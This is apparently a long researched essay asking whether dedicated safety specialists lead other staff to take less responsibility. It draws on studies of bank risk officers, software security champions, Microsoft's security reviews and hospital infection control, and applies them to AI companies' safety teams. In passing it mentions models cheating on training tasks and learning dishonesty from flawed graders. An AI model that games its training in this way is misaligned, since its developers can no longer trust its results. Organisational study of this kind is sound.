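Only the second explanation concerns ownership. The University of Toronto compared hiring a chief risk officer to giving a pyromaniac the job of fire warden. A risk officer who encourages risk-taking may endanger a bank however careful everybody else is. An AI company whose safety team wanted above all to help products ship would have a similar problem, even if its capability researchers were as careful as ever.

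### What the derivatives data can't separate

Pernell and colleagues knew which banks had a risk officer and what those banks held, but not what the managers were thinking. Suppose a bank appoints a risk officer and its swaps rise from $10 billion to $15 billion. The holdings would be the same whether the officer had urged the trading desks to do more or the desks had stopped turning down doubtful trades.

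The kinds of derivatives don't show which explanation is right either. Officers who wanted to use their whole risk limit would favor private contracts, because a bank can tailor them to the exact risk it wants. But managers who had stopped worrying would also have moved into these riskier contracts, since they had never needed to hold back from the safer ones. Dobbin had a version of the first explanation before the 2017 study. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a notice for one of his talks, says that risk officers trained to maximize risk-adjusted returns took their firms to the edge of the "risk cliff."

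A bank's records could help distinguish the two explanations. If trading desks rejected 30 trades a month on their own before the officer arrived and 10 a month afterwards, that would suggest licensing. If they rejected just as many but the officer kept proposing new kinds of trade, that would point to the officer's agenda. An AI company could similarly count how many flawed tasks its capability researchers reject before the safety team sees them.

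The causation could also be reversed, if banks that planned to expand in derivatives hired a risk officer first. Pernell and colleagues answer that new regulation prompted the appointments. But the regulations applied to all of these banks, and only about a quarter had appointed a risk officer by 2008, so the rest evidently thought they didn't need one.

Canadian banks are a puzzle for both explanations. Many also appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 crisis, yet they got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered whether Canadian risk officers had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. If having a risk officer were enough to make other managers careless, Canadian banks should have suffered too, unless something else, such as stricter regulation, protected them.

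### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli reached a much more favorable conclusion about risk specialists (*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, 2012). They studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company every year on how strong and independent its risk staff were.

Four of the six parts of the score concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five highest-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. For the other two, a bank scored higher if at least one independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and if the committee met more often than average. Many officers had little standing. Banks had one in about 81% of the yearly observations,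 but the officer was an executive in 40% and among the top five earners in 21%.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's risk by averaging the losses on its shares over their worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen days a year. The average loss was 4.7%. They called this measure tail risk because it captures the rare large losses that a risk officer is supposed to prevent.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored banks on the strength of their risk functions and found that banks with higher scores had lower tail risk in the following year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk when they compared banks with each other, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. Shareholders' loss on a typical bad day would then be about 4.4% by the first estimate or 4.1% by the second, instead of 4.7%. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis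 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and employ stronger risk officers, without the officers themselves making any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the years that followed, and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. A bank's attitude to risk seems hard to change, even after large losses.

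Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any part of its culture that stays the same. Ellul and Yerramilli also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own attitude to risk should have little effect on what its peers did. The link between stronger risk functions and lower tail risk remained, and they concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain all of it. They still thought it very difficult to show that strong risk functions caused the lower tail risk.

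When they split the score, the lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with better board oversight, and the higher profits mainly with a better-paid risk officer. Banks may therefore have avoided the largest losses partly because their directors stayed attentive. This is more consistent with line accountability than with the idea that a specialist is enough.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured the risk of the whole bank, which is weak evidence about ownership. Traders could have become less careful after a strong risk officer arrived, while the officer stopped more bad trades than the traders' carelessness added. The equivalent in the example of the 100 flawed tasks is a safety team that catches enough flaws to make up for the researchers' carelessness.

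### When the law made banks appoint a risk officer

In a fairer test, some banks would have to appoint a risk officer whether or not they wanted one. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came close to this. The act and the rules that followed required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

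At the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and three universities, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used this change as a natural experiment. They collected data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared the banks that had to make an appointment with banks that had already made one. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. The estimated effect of the appointment is

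(change in risk at the banks that had to appoint) − (change in risk at the banks that already had an officer).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a calmer economy or the other rules in the act.

Of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold, 19 already had a chief risk officer in 2010, so the result for risk officers depends on four banks. At those four, risk rose relative to the others by about 23% of the typical level. This increase only weakly supports Pernell and colleagues, because it was no longer statistically significant once Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

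An invented example shows why those two years could matter so much. Suppose that shares in the banks that already had an officer moved by an average of 3% a day in the years before the act, which include the crisis, and shares in the other four moved by 2.5%. After the act, both move by 1.5%. Risk has fallen by 1.5 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, so the formula gives an "increase" of half a point for the second group, even though those banks became safer. Something similar probably happened here, since the crisis hit harder at the banks that already had an officer.

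The result for board risk committees is based on more banks, 14 that had to set one up and 38 that already had one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no effect on the daily movement of the banks' shares. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, and again found no effect. They couldn't do the same for risk officers, because only three usable banks were close enough to $50 billion. In the journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, they concluded that there was no evidence that either the committees or the officers had an effect. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average.

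With four banks, only a very large effect would be detectable, so this evidence can't rule out that a risk officer helps or harms. It also concerns banks that had no risk officer until the law required one, and some of them may have given the new officer no power. The word "risk" appeared 170 times in the average bank's filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues acknowledged that the increase might be window dressing.

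### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Banks and years | What it compared | How it measured risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | 157 banks, 1995–2010 | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | Holdings of derivatives | More of the riskiest kinds at banks with an officer |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 banks, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk functions | Share-price losses on the worst 5% of days | Smaller losses at banks with stronger functions |
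| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Banks that had to appoint an officer and banks that already had one | Mainly daily movements in share price | No reliable effect |

Pernell and colleagues covered the same years as Ellul and Yerramilli, so the period can't explain why their findings disagree. It may help explain why Balasubramanyan and colleagues found so little effect. After 2010 all large banks faced new limits and tests, which left a risk officer less room to make a difference in either direction. Pernell also says risk officers largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crisis.

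The researchers used different definitions of a chief risk officer. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one, compared with about 27% of those that Pernell and colleagues studied. Ellul and Yerramilli studied banks that were larger on average, but they also counted people with other titles, such as a chief credit officer responsible for the whole bank. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only people with "risk" in their title. Some banks may therefore have been counted as having a chief risk officer in one study but not in another.

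Differences in risk officers' power could partly reconcile these results. An officer with a title but no authority might make traders feel that someone was watching the risks, without stopping any of their trades. A well-paid officer with an attentive board might block enough trades to make the bank safer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that shares did better in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, but that merely having a risk committee made no difference.

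But power is only part of the answer, because the risk officers Pernell studied had plenty of it. According to the University of Toronto, banks had made them executives and given them much more influence, which they used to promote derivatives. A powerful officer can push a bank towards more risk or less, depending on the officer's goals. At an AI company, a safety team's budget and right to stop work therefore matter less if the company judges the team by how smoothly releases go.

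The studies also measured different risks. A bank that uses derivatives to insure itself against losses could hold more of them and have fewer days of extreme losses. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives did not have higher tail risk; if anything, it was very slightly lower. So a rise in derivatives of the kind that worried Pernell and colleagues might not show up in tail risk, at least until a crisis.

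In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with stronger risk functions traded fewer derivatives, but in the final version they found no significant link during the crisis years. This change is a reason for caution about any claim that risk officers raise or lower derivatives trading, including the claim of Pernell and colleagues.

### What risk staff get to hear

Risk specialists depend on what other people tell them, a problem the studies above barely address. JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it suffered a trading loss in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. The London investment unit where the loss occurred also had its own risk officer. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the US Senate that the unit had misinformed senior managers, who then misinformed the committee.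 He thought it unrealistic to expect the committee to catch this.

A safety team at an AI company would be just as badly placed if researchers sent it only the tasks they were proud of. JPMorgan already had a second layer of specialists, so adding one at an AI company wouldn't help much.

How risk staff work with other departments probably affects what they hear. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) studied two banks in detail and held 53 interviews with risk staff at five others. Some risk staff tried to measure everything and kept apart as an independent group of experts. They had little to say about dangers that nobody could measure. Others relied more on judgment and deliberately blurred the line between themselves and the business to influence its decisions.

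Many alignment problems are hard to measure, which favors the second approach. But the first makes it clear to everyone where the specialists' job ends. If a safety researcher joins every discussion of a training task and makes suggestions, the researcher who built the task may come to feel that they designed it together and that neither of them in particular is responsible for its flaws.

### Compliance departments that nobody had to fear

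Compliance staff, who check that a bank obeys the law, usually seem to have the opposite bias to the one that Pernell and colleagues saw in risk officers. According to the UC Irvine notice, researchers have found that compliance professionals exaggerate the chance of punishment by the government, which makes their own jobs more important. Exaggerated warnings should frighten other employees into taking more care, if they believe them.

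The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated British banks after their rescue had cost taxpayers up to £133 billion and traders and others had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate used in contracts around the world. The commission saw the three lines model as a source of false comfort. It compared the banks' systems of control to Potemkin villages, the fake settlements supposedly built to impress a Russian empress. Executives who knew most about the risks sometimes had no access to the board.

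The commission was struck by how rarely anyone blew the whistle, even on Libor, where the misconduct was blatant and prolonged. Speaking up is one part of ownership, and it was rare at these banks, which had compliance departments. That doesn't show that the departments caused the silence. Staff may have feared for their jobs. The commission also found that banks paid large bonuses before the long-term results of a decision were known. Staff who stood to gain from misconduct had little reason to report it, whether or not someone else was responsible for catching it.

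The regulators' system was also weaker than it looked. Under the Approved Persons Regime, regulators vetted people before they took important jobs at a bank. NIESR's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, a comment by a British economic research institute, described this as no more than a gateway. Once approved, bankers had little to fear, because nobody had written down what each person was responsible for. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the commission, called personal accountability "little more than an illusion" in many parts of banking, according to Pioneers Post's *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (2013).

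### A name for every responsibility

The commission recommended attaching each key responsibility in a bank to a named senior person, who would keep it even if he delegated the work or took the decision as part of a group. The government accepted the idea, and the Senior Managers regime came into force for banks in March 2016.

One aim was to abolish the "Macavity defence," named after T. S. Eliot's cat who is never at the scene of the crime. A member of the commission said in a parliamentary debate that a senior manager should no longer be able to say "I didn't know" or "I wasn't there" (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2013).

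The commission's most disputed proposal was to shift the burden of proof to managers. If a regulator successfully acted against a bank, the responsible managers would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Usually a regulator has to prove that a manager did something wrong, which is hard when the manager claims he knew nothing. The commission also proposed making it a crime for senior people to do their jobs recklessly.

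CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's commentary, objected that the old system had worked reasonably well for ten years, that boards take the most important decisions together, and that it was unfair to punish a person whose guilt the regulator couldn't prove. The point about joint decisions is weak, because the commission's complaint was that bankers used them to avoid personal responsibility. The point about proof is better, and Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof in May 2016, two months after the regime began. The regulator now has to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

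That compromise would matter a great deal at an AI company. An investigator may find it very hard to prove that the head of a training run was careless about a flaw the model learned from one of thousands of graders. Requiring the head to keep a record of what he checked would help, though he might then spend his time on the record instead of on checking.

Naming a senior person could also encourage everyone below them to relax, as the subordinates in the choking experiment may have done. The commission seems to have expected this problem, because it proposed a second set of rules for less senior staff who could seriously harm a bank or its customers. These staff would also have to meet standards of conduct, and regulators could act against them if they breached those standards. Equivalent rules at an AI company would cover the researchers who build graders as well as the head of the run.

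### Pay that waits for the consequences

The commission thought bonuses undermined responsibility because banks paid them too early. It wanted banks to defer much more of the pay of senior people and others who could do serious harm, in many cases for up to ten years, and to cancel the deferred pay if misconduct was discovered.

Suppose a researcher earns a $100,000 bonus for a model and has knowingly left a flaw in its training. The flaw has a 2% chance of being discovered within a year and a 20% chance within five. If the company can cancel the bonus only within the first year, she loses $2,000 on average by leaving the flaw. If the company has five years, she loses $20,000 on average, and fixing the flaw is much more likely to be worth an afternoon's work.

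Deferred pay can also hold people accountable after they leave, since a company can cancel money it still owes them even if they now work for a rival. It doesn't help when nobody can tell who was responsible for a flaw. If researchers could lose their bonuses for flaws they reported themselves, they would have a new reason to keep quiet, so the company would need to exempt people who come forward.

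It is hard to tell how much a regime like this changes behavior. The Senior Managers regime began for all British banks at once, which left no similar banks outside it for comparison. Few punishments could mean either that the regime is deterring misconduct or that the regulator is failing to catch it. NIESR said at the outset that the regime's success would depend on its precise standards, on whether regulators could enforce them, and on the penalties. A more direct check on ownership would be to ask junior bankers every year which risks they considered their responsibility, and to compare their answers with the concerns they had raised.

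## Evidence from software companies on security teams and security champions

Software companies divide their work much as AI companies do. Developers add features that customers will pay for, while a smaller group of security specialists tries to stop attackers from breaking in. A program can sell well for years with a serious weakness in it. The developer responsible may have changed teams or employers before anyone exploits it, so she has about as little to fear from it as a capability researcher has from a flawed grader.

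Personal accountability should be easier to arrange in software companies than in AI companies. When attackers get in through a bad piece of code, a software company can usually find the code and can normally tell from its records who wrote and approved it. An AI company can rarely trace a model's dishonesty to one grader. If software developers still leave security to specialists, AI companies should expect their researchers to leave safety to specialists at least as much.

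### Whether developers leave security to others

Xie, Lipford and Chu interviewed professional programmers for a 2011 paper on why programmers make security errors. The programmers understood security well but did not consistently apply what they knew. In slides about the interviews, Chu and Xie (2011) listed reliance on frameworks and processes as part of this pattern.

Relying on a process, which might include a security review before release, looks a lot like diffusion of responsibility. A framework is ready-made code for routine jobs such as logging users in. Relying on one is often wise, since its makers have usually tested it more thoroughly than a developer could test her own code, but it becomes a problem when she assumes the framework covers a danger it doesn't.

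Chu and Xie also distinguished between two reasons for checking what users type into a program. A programmer may check that a date of birth is a real date because the program would otherwise fail. She has less reason to check whether someone has hidden a database command in the same box, because the program works for honest users without that check. Researchers similarly have reason to fix a task that a model can cheat on even if they don't feel responsible for safety, so work that resembles the second check is a better sign of ownership.

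Some security lapses have little to do with responsibility. Chu and Xie quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who studied his own programming errors and admitted, "I often forget the most obvious things." Xie (2012) writes in *Interactive programming support for secure software development* that many developers have never had adequate training in secure programming, and that even well-trained ones make security errors. A developer who forgets a check needs a reminder while she is typing, and telling her that security is her job probably won't help much.

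Developers mostly say they care about security. In a survey announced in *CHI 2019 paper accepted* (Chiasson, 2019), Hala Assal and Chiasson asked 123 developers about their security practices and what encouraged or discouraged them. The developers generally rejected statements that implied ignoring or postponing security, though it usually wasn't their main objective. Assal and Chiasson traced the obstacles to security to the companies, some of which had no security plan.

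This evidence suggests that developers feel responsible for security but don't always have the time or support to act on it. However, survey respondents know which answers about security are respectable. They may also be sincerely wrong about what influences them, as the students in the seizure experiment were. A developer could say in a survey that security shouldn't be postponed and still regularly postpone it.

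In interviews reported in *Motivations and Amotivations for Software Security* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018), developers who were motivated from within had better attitudes to security than those motivated by outside pressure. It might be that pressure worsens people's attitudes, or it might equally be that companies mostly need to pressure people who already didn't care.

Developers also need to stay motivated when they return to ordinary work. *Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller et al., 2017) examines a development group whose product had been tested by security consultants, who reported the vulnerabilities they found. The study started from the premise that such audits, and training, can motivate developers to adopt security practices, but that it is unclear how this motivation interacts with a company's structures and routines. A developer may finish an audit determined to do better,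 but still have the same list of features to build and no time set aside for anything else. An AI company that brings in outside testers for two weeks would have the same problem unless it also changed how researchers spend the rest of the year.

### How a champions program works

A security champion works in the development team, so her knowledge of security stays there after consultants leave. The company starts by choosing one person in each team. OX Security's *Why You Need Security Champions, and How to Identify Them* suggests that this person can be a programmer, tester, software architect or product manager. Volunteers seem a better choice than people whose managers picked them, if Assal and Chiasson are right about internal motivation.

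The champion then needs some training, though less than a specialist does. She has to recognize common weaknesses and know when a problem is beyond her. *The Security Champion Role*, a guide from the Norwegian consultancy Bouvet, says new champions can start without knowing anything about threat modeling, an exercise in which a team works out how someone might attack its product. Bouvet also gives them a checklist to use on every project.

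A security champion's manager has to set aside time for the role, or the champion will spend it meeting deadlines. If a company has 100 development teams and ten security specialists who each work 40 hours a week, each team gets four hours of a specialist's time a week. Appointing 100 champions for four hours a week each doubles the time available for security, but the company loses 400 hours of feature work a week, as much as ten full-time developers do.

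Finally, the champion needs access to the security department. OX Security describes champions as an extension of that department and as the single point of contact for their teams. A champion might meet the specialists every month and be able to call one of them the same day. Without this access, she would have the title but would have to guess at the answers to hard questions.

The main argument for security champions is speed. According to Black Duck, a security company, some teams complete their whole development cycle in two weeks and others in a day, which is too fast for a traditional central security group. Reinforcement learning researchers have a similar problem because they work with thousands of tasks. A champion who works among them could check a doubtful grader the same day, while it is still easy to fix.

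### Whether champions make software safer

Advice on creating security champions is easier to find than evidence that they work. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* presents a case study and possible steps for establishing and maintaining the role. It treats security as an innovation that needs someone in the team to promote it. It argues that every developer should know a minimum about security, but that each team also needs someone to turn to for help when things get difficult.

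*Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023), a systematic literature review, also covers how to set up the role. A distant security department has the most trouble with agile teams, because they develop software in short cycles. Such research can help a company design a program. But a case study of teams with champions can't show how the same teams would have done without them, and a review can't provide that comparison if the original studies didn't make it.

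The companies that recommend champions most enthusiastically often sell security products or advice. Black Duck, for example, does this and also runs BSIMM, a long-running survey of the security practices companies use. Surveys like this can show that companies with champions tend to have security programs that are more developed in other respects, but not that champions are the reason, because those companies probably buy better tools too.

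Counting vulnerabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because a good champion finds weaknesses that nobody was looking for. Her team's count may rise in her first year even as its software gets safer. A company could get better evidence by assigning champions to teams at random, as suggested earlier for safety specialists, and having the same outside testers attack the products of teams with and without one. To test the effect on ownership, it would also have to record how much security work the other developers did.

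### When everyone leaves it to the champion

The main reason to doubt the idea is that those other developers might now leave the work to the champion. A company that calls her the single point of contact may encourage this.

Suppose each member of a team of eight spends an hour a week on security, for a total of eight hours. One of them becomes the champion and spends five hours. If the others carry on as before, the total rises to 12. But if each of the other seven cuts back to less than about 26 minutes, the team does less security work than it did without a champion. If they stop altogether, the total falls to five hours, and the champion has to look for mistakes in code that the other seven know better than she does.

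Developers may find it even easier to depend on a champion than on a security department. Getting an answer from another department can take days, so a developer has some reason to work it out herself, but asking a colleague at the next desk takes a minute. She will get better answers by asking, but she may never learn to find them on her own.

Bouvet warns that a champion who doesn't involve the team often achieves less than she would like. It suggests running a threat modeling session with everyone or rewarding colleagues who find bugs. In the earlier equations, the champion's hours would then make the other developers' hours more productive instead of replacing them. At an AI company, a champion could go through ten of a model's most suspicious attempts with her colleagues every week, and leave each of them to fix their own graders.

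A company could also rotate the security champion role every six months. In a team of eight, everyone would have done it after four years, which should spread both the skill and the sense of responsibility. But each of them would know less than someone who had been champion the whole time. Rotation probably makes more sense if the team's usual mistakes are simple ones that anybody could spot after a little practice.

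None of this requires the champion to be accountable for the team's security. Under line accountability, the head of the team would still be accountable, and the champion would be one of the people helping. If managers instead blame the champion for every weakness, they will soon struggle to find volunteers.

### Microsoft's attempt to make security everyone's job

Microsoft took a more direct approach in 2024, after two recent intrusions, and made security part of every employee's performance review. In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group apparently broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials, according to GeekWire. In January 2024, Microsoft revealed that a Russian state-sponsored group had entered its internal systems and executives' email.

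The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in April 2024 that the first intrusion was preventable. It blamed a corporate culture at Microsoft that gave low priority to security spending and careful risk management, as TechRepublic reported. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee the fixes themselves and all senior leaders to be accountable for them.

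In May, Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that security would come before every other feature, and that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. Chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if this meant delaying new features. The review rule followed on August 5.

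Under the rule, every employee set a "Security Core Priority" as part of the company's regular reviews, held two or three times a year. Part of the priority was the same for everyone, and employees could add commitments that suited their own jobs. They then discussed their progress with their managers. Kathleen Hogan, who ran human resources, wrote that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise" and asked employees to speak up and look for ways to improve security. The rule thus covered effort, speaking up and accountability, three of the four parts of ownership, and Hogan evidently hoped that employees would also come to feel responsible, which is the fourth.

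Microsoft kept its specialists and appointed 13 deputy chief information security officers, some to oversee security inside particular engineering divisions and others to run company-wide functions. By September 2024 it was devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security program, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). After one of the most public failures in the industry, Microsoft decided it needed more specialists and more shared responsibility, whereas Musk presents a safety team and shared responsibility as alternatives.

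### How much a review can change

Reviews help determine bonuses at Microsoft, but GeekWire reported that the company gave no specifics about how much the security priority could affect pay. The size of that effect could determine whether the rule works. In the earlier example of a researcher with ten hours to divide, tripling the reward for an hour of safety work from 0.3 points to 0.9 would not change how she divides them, because an hour of capability work would still earn her 1 point.

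If a minimum requirement means an engineer can't get a good review without two hours of safety work, she will do two hours and then stop. The result then depends on what counts towards the minimum. A manager can easily check that she took a course, but needs some skill to judge whether she designed a login page carefully. OpenAI, which now counts safety in the reviews of people who lead training runs, has the same difficulty.

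One episode suggests that the rule could not protect engineers from executives who wanted to move quickly. In 2025, while performance reviews still included the security priority, Microsoft added an xAI coding model to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. An anonymous employee complained that it had been "pushed out with a rushed security review, a coerced and unwilling engineering team," as quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a copy of an article by the Verge reporter Tom Warren. If this single account is accurate, the engineers took security seriously and the pressure came from above. Former employees have alleged similar pressure at xAI and SpaceX.

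### Results by 2026

By July 2026, Microsoft's program had reached three of its objectives, was close to three more and had made significant progress on another twelve, according to the company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login protection covered 99.97% of user-device combinations and that the company had shut down 1.4 million unused apps.

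Most of these figures are weak evidence about ownership. For example, engineering defaults now stop 83% of Microsoft's pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software, from downloading components from unapproved sources. These defaults make the company safer by requiring less of developers, who can't make that mistake in those pipelines however little they care about security. This is an excellent way to prevent a known error, and AI companies could copy it by automatically stripping the later history from every bug-fixing task.

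More than 99% of Microsoft's full-time employees completed a mandatory course, but this mainly shows that they complied with a requirement. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that 50,000 employees had taken part in its security academy by April 2025. This is a better sign of ownership, though it doesn't show that those employees write safer code.

Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) comes closest to measuring whether engineers feel responsible for security. It reported that their sentiment about security had improved since February 2024, six months before the review rule began. Over the same period, Microsoft also tied executives' pay to security and told all staff to put security first, so the improvement can't be credited to the reviews alone. The engineers also knew which answers their employer wanted, which may have influenced what they reported.

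In September 2026 the company's leaders said the effort to change its culture was working (Geller, 2026, *Accountability, oversight and AI*). Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, an outsider's commentary, said it was hard to tell whether the program was working. Even the number of successful attacks would be an uncertain measure, because attackers improve too, and a company might just be lucky to go two years without a serious intrusion.

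### What became of the rule

The original rule lasted about fifteen months. In November 2025 Microsoft dropped its companywide core priorities for security and diversity from reviews, according to Warren's article. Employees no longer had to answer the question, "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" They instead filled in a simpler form about their results, how they had achieved them, recent setbacks and future goals.

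Employees still had to plan some security work. Microsoft told them that core priorities had become goals, "with at least one goal focused on security," and People Matters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that security was the only priority still required. But employees no longer had to answer a separate review question about security, so they could write a review almost entirely about features and leave it to the manager to ask about it.

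One employee said the diversity requirement, which had used the same format for longer, had seemed "completely insincere and performative" from the start. Nobody in the article says this about the security requirement, and breaches give Microsoft a commercial reason to be sincere about it. Still, an employee who has learned to fill in the diversity box with suitable phrases can do the same with the security box.

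Microsoft's security goal is apparently still in place. In February, Nadella (2026) named security and quality as core priorities in *Updates in two of our core priorities*. In July, Microsoft called security a core responsibility for every employee and said it was strengthening its performance expectations.

Microsoft has kept changing the reviews around that goal. *‘Retired’: Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had adopted a five-level rating system that put more weight on distinguishing between employees, and was retiring a tool that let them request feedback from colleagues and share it with their managers. Microsoft said feedback worked better in everyday conversation. But colleagues are often the only people who know that a developer spent a day removing a weakness nobody had asked her about. If they don't tell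 her manager, her rating will depend on more visible work.

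## Evidence from hospitals on patient safety officers and infection control staff

Hospitals are a better place than banks or software companies to find out whether safety specialists make people safer. A hospital can usually count the patients who caught an infection or died, while a software company may never learn that an attacker got in. But researchers have seldom measured what the other hospital staff did, so hospitals are not much better for finding out whether specialists lead everyone else to do less.

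Hospitals employ several kinds of safety specialist. An infection control nurse tracks infections across the hospital and teaches other staff to prevent them. A ward pharmacist checks the drugs that doctors prescribe. A rapid response team comes to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward suddenly gets worse. A patient safety officer works on harm of every kind.

These specialists differ in how much of other people's work they can take over. An infection control nurse can't wash her colleagues' hands for them, so most of her work succeeds only if they do more. A pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose can correct it without telling the doctor, who then learns nothing, or can call the doctor and explain. A rapid response team temporarily takes over much of a patient's care. The earlier equations imply that ward staff would reduce their own safety efforts least in response to the infection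 control nurse and most in response to the rapid response team.

A nurse who skips washing her hands is in much the same position as a researcher who leaves a flawed task unfixed. She saves a minute, most of her patients come to no harm, and if one gets an infection, it is hard to tell whose hands carried it.

### Infection control staff

The best-known study of infection control programs is SENIC, the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, by Haley and colleagues (1985). *Knowledge and Training Needs in Nosocomial Infection among Hospital Staff* reports that American hospitals cut nosocomial (hospital-acquired) infections by about 32% when their programs had four components, including at least one full-time infection control specialist. Few hospitals put every component in place, according to *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries*.

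Outcomes improved, but the 32% reduction doesn't show how the ward staff's own efforts changed. Suppose a hospital has 100 infections a year before it sets up a program and 68 after. The ward staff may have been exactly as careful as before. They may have relaxed so much that infections would have risen to 136 without the specialists, who halved that number. Or they may have become more careful and prevented most of the 32 infections themselves. The last possibility seems the most likely, because the programs included training and feedback on infection rates, which work only if ward staff act on them.

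Later trials provide less evidence that infection control teams improve outcomes. *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* reviewed nine trials, in hospitals, a dialysis unit and nursing homes, that randomly assigned whole groups to have an infection control team or not. The teams had no significant effect on infections or deaths from them. All nine trials had a high risk of bias, and the reviewers had very low certainty in these results, so the teams may have had a benefit that the trials missed.

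The same review also reports what other staff did, which is rarely measured. Some of the teams worked with link nurses, who are ward nurses with extra infection control duties, much like security champions. In those trials, nurses followed infection control rules significantly better than nurses in the comparison groups, and the reviewers had moderate certainty in this result. Adding specialists seems to have led other staff to do more, at least when the specialists had a partner on the ward.

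But compliance scores can exaggerate how much behavior has changed. *Infection control link nurses in acute care hospitals*, a review of mostly weak studies, describes an 850-bed private hospital in China where link nurses helped run a hand hygiene campaign and monitor the results. Compliance rose by two-thirds, from 50% to 83%, but hand rub use rose by only about 12%, from 8.1 to 9.1 liters per 1,000 patient-days. Staff may have washed with soap instead, or they may have cleaned their hands mostly when a colleague was watching.

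Soap and hand rub use is a helpful measure because it doesn't rely on staff reporting how careful they are. At a Japanese university hospital in the same review, hand soap use rose by 17.3% after link nurses started work, and the rate of MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, fell from 6.3% to 5.0%. There were only a few link nurses, so other staff probably used much of the extra soap. The fall in MRSA has other possible explanations, including that the rate had been unusually high to begin with. An AI company could similarly count how many of a model's attempts its researchers open.

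Even a large fall in infections can be hard to attribute to infection control specialists. *A comparative analysis of cluster based interventions on healthcare-associated infections* reports that infections at one hospital fell from 9.34 per 1,000 patient-days in 2015–2019 to 7.29 in 2020–2024. The hospital had about one specialist for every 200 beds in 2020, fewer than the one for every 69 to 152 beds reported in recent studies elsewhere. The later period also included the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave everyone in the hospital new reasons to wear masks and wash their hands.

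### Rapid response teams

Rapid response teams began in Australia in the 1990s and spread around the world, according to *Development of Job Standards for Nurse‐Led Rapid Response Teams*. They usually include doctors and nurses with intensive care experience. Ward staff call them when a patient shows warning signs such as low oxygen or low blood pressure.

The MERIT trial (2005) randomly assigned hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team or continue without one. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* notes that the trial failed to show a benefit, though less direct evidence suggests that earlier treatment helps. Crowding out could explain the result if ward staff watched their patients less closely because the team was there. But the teams may also have made no difference, or ward staff may have called them too late. Distinguishing between these explanations would require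 measuring the ward staff's own work.

Some hospitals have the patient's usual doctors and nurses respond instead of a separate team. One such system was associated with lower mortality, though it also included trained physician assistants. This slightly supports leaving responsibility with the people who already do the work. But *Emergency critical care* cites a systematic review in which the best results came from mature, dedicated teams that ward staff had to call when a patient met set criteria. Mandatory calls leave less to the ward nurse's judgment, but she also doesn't have to work up the courage to call.

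People usually worry that these teams deskill ward staff. In a Portuguese study that *Emergency critical care* also cites, the team's most common tasks included giving fluids, helping patients breathe with a bag and mask, and putting in intravenous lines. Ward staff need some of these skills too, and may lose a chance to practice them each time the team takes over. But the team typically stayed for 35 minutes, so ward staff still had to look after the patient for the rest of the day.

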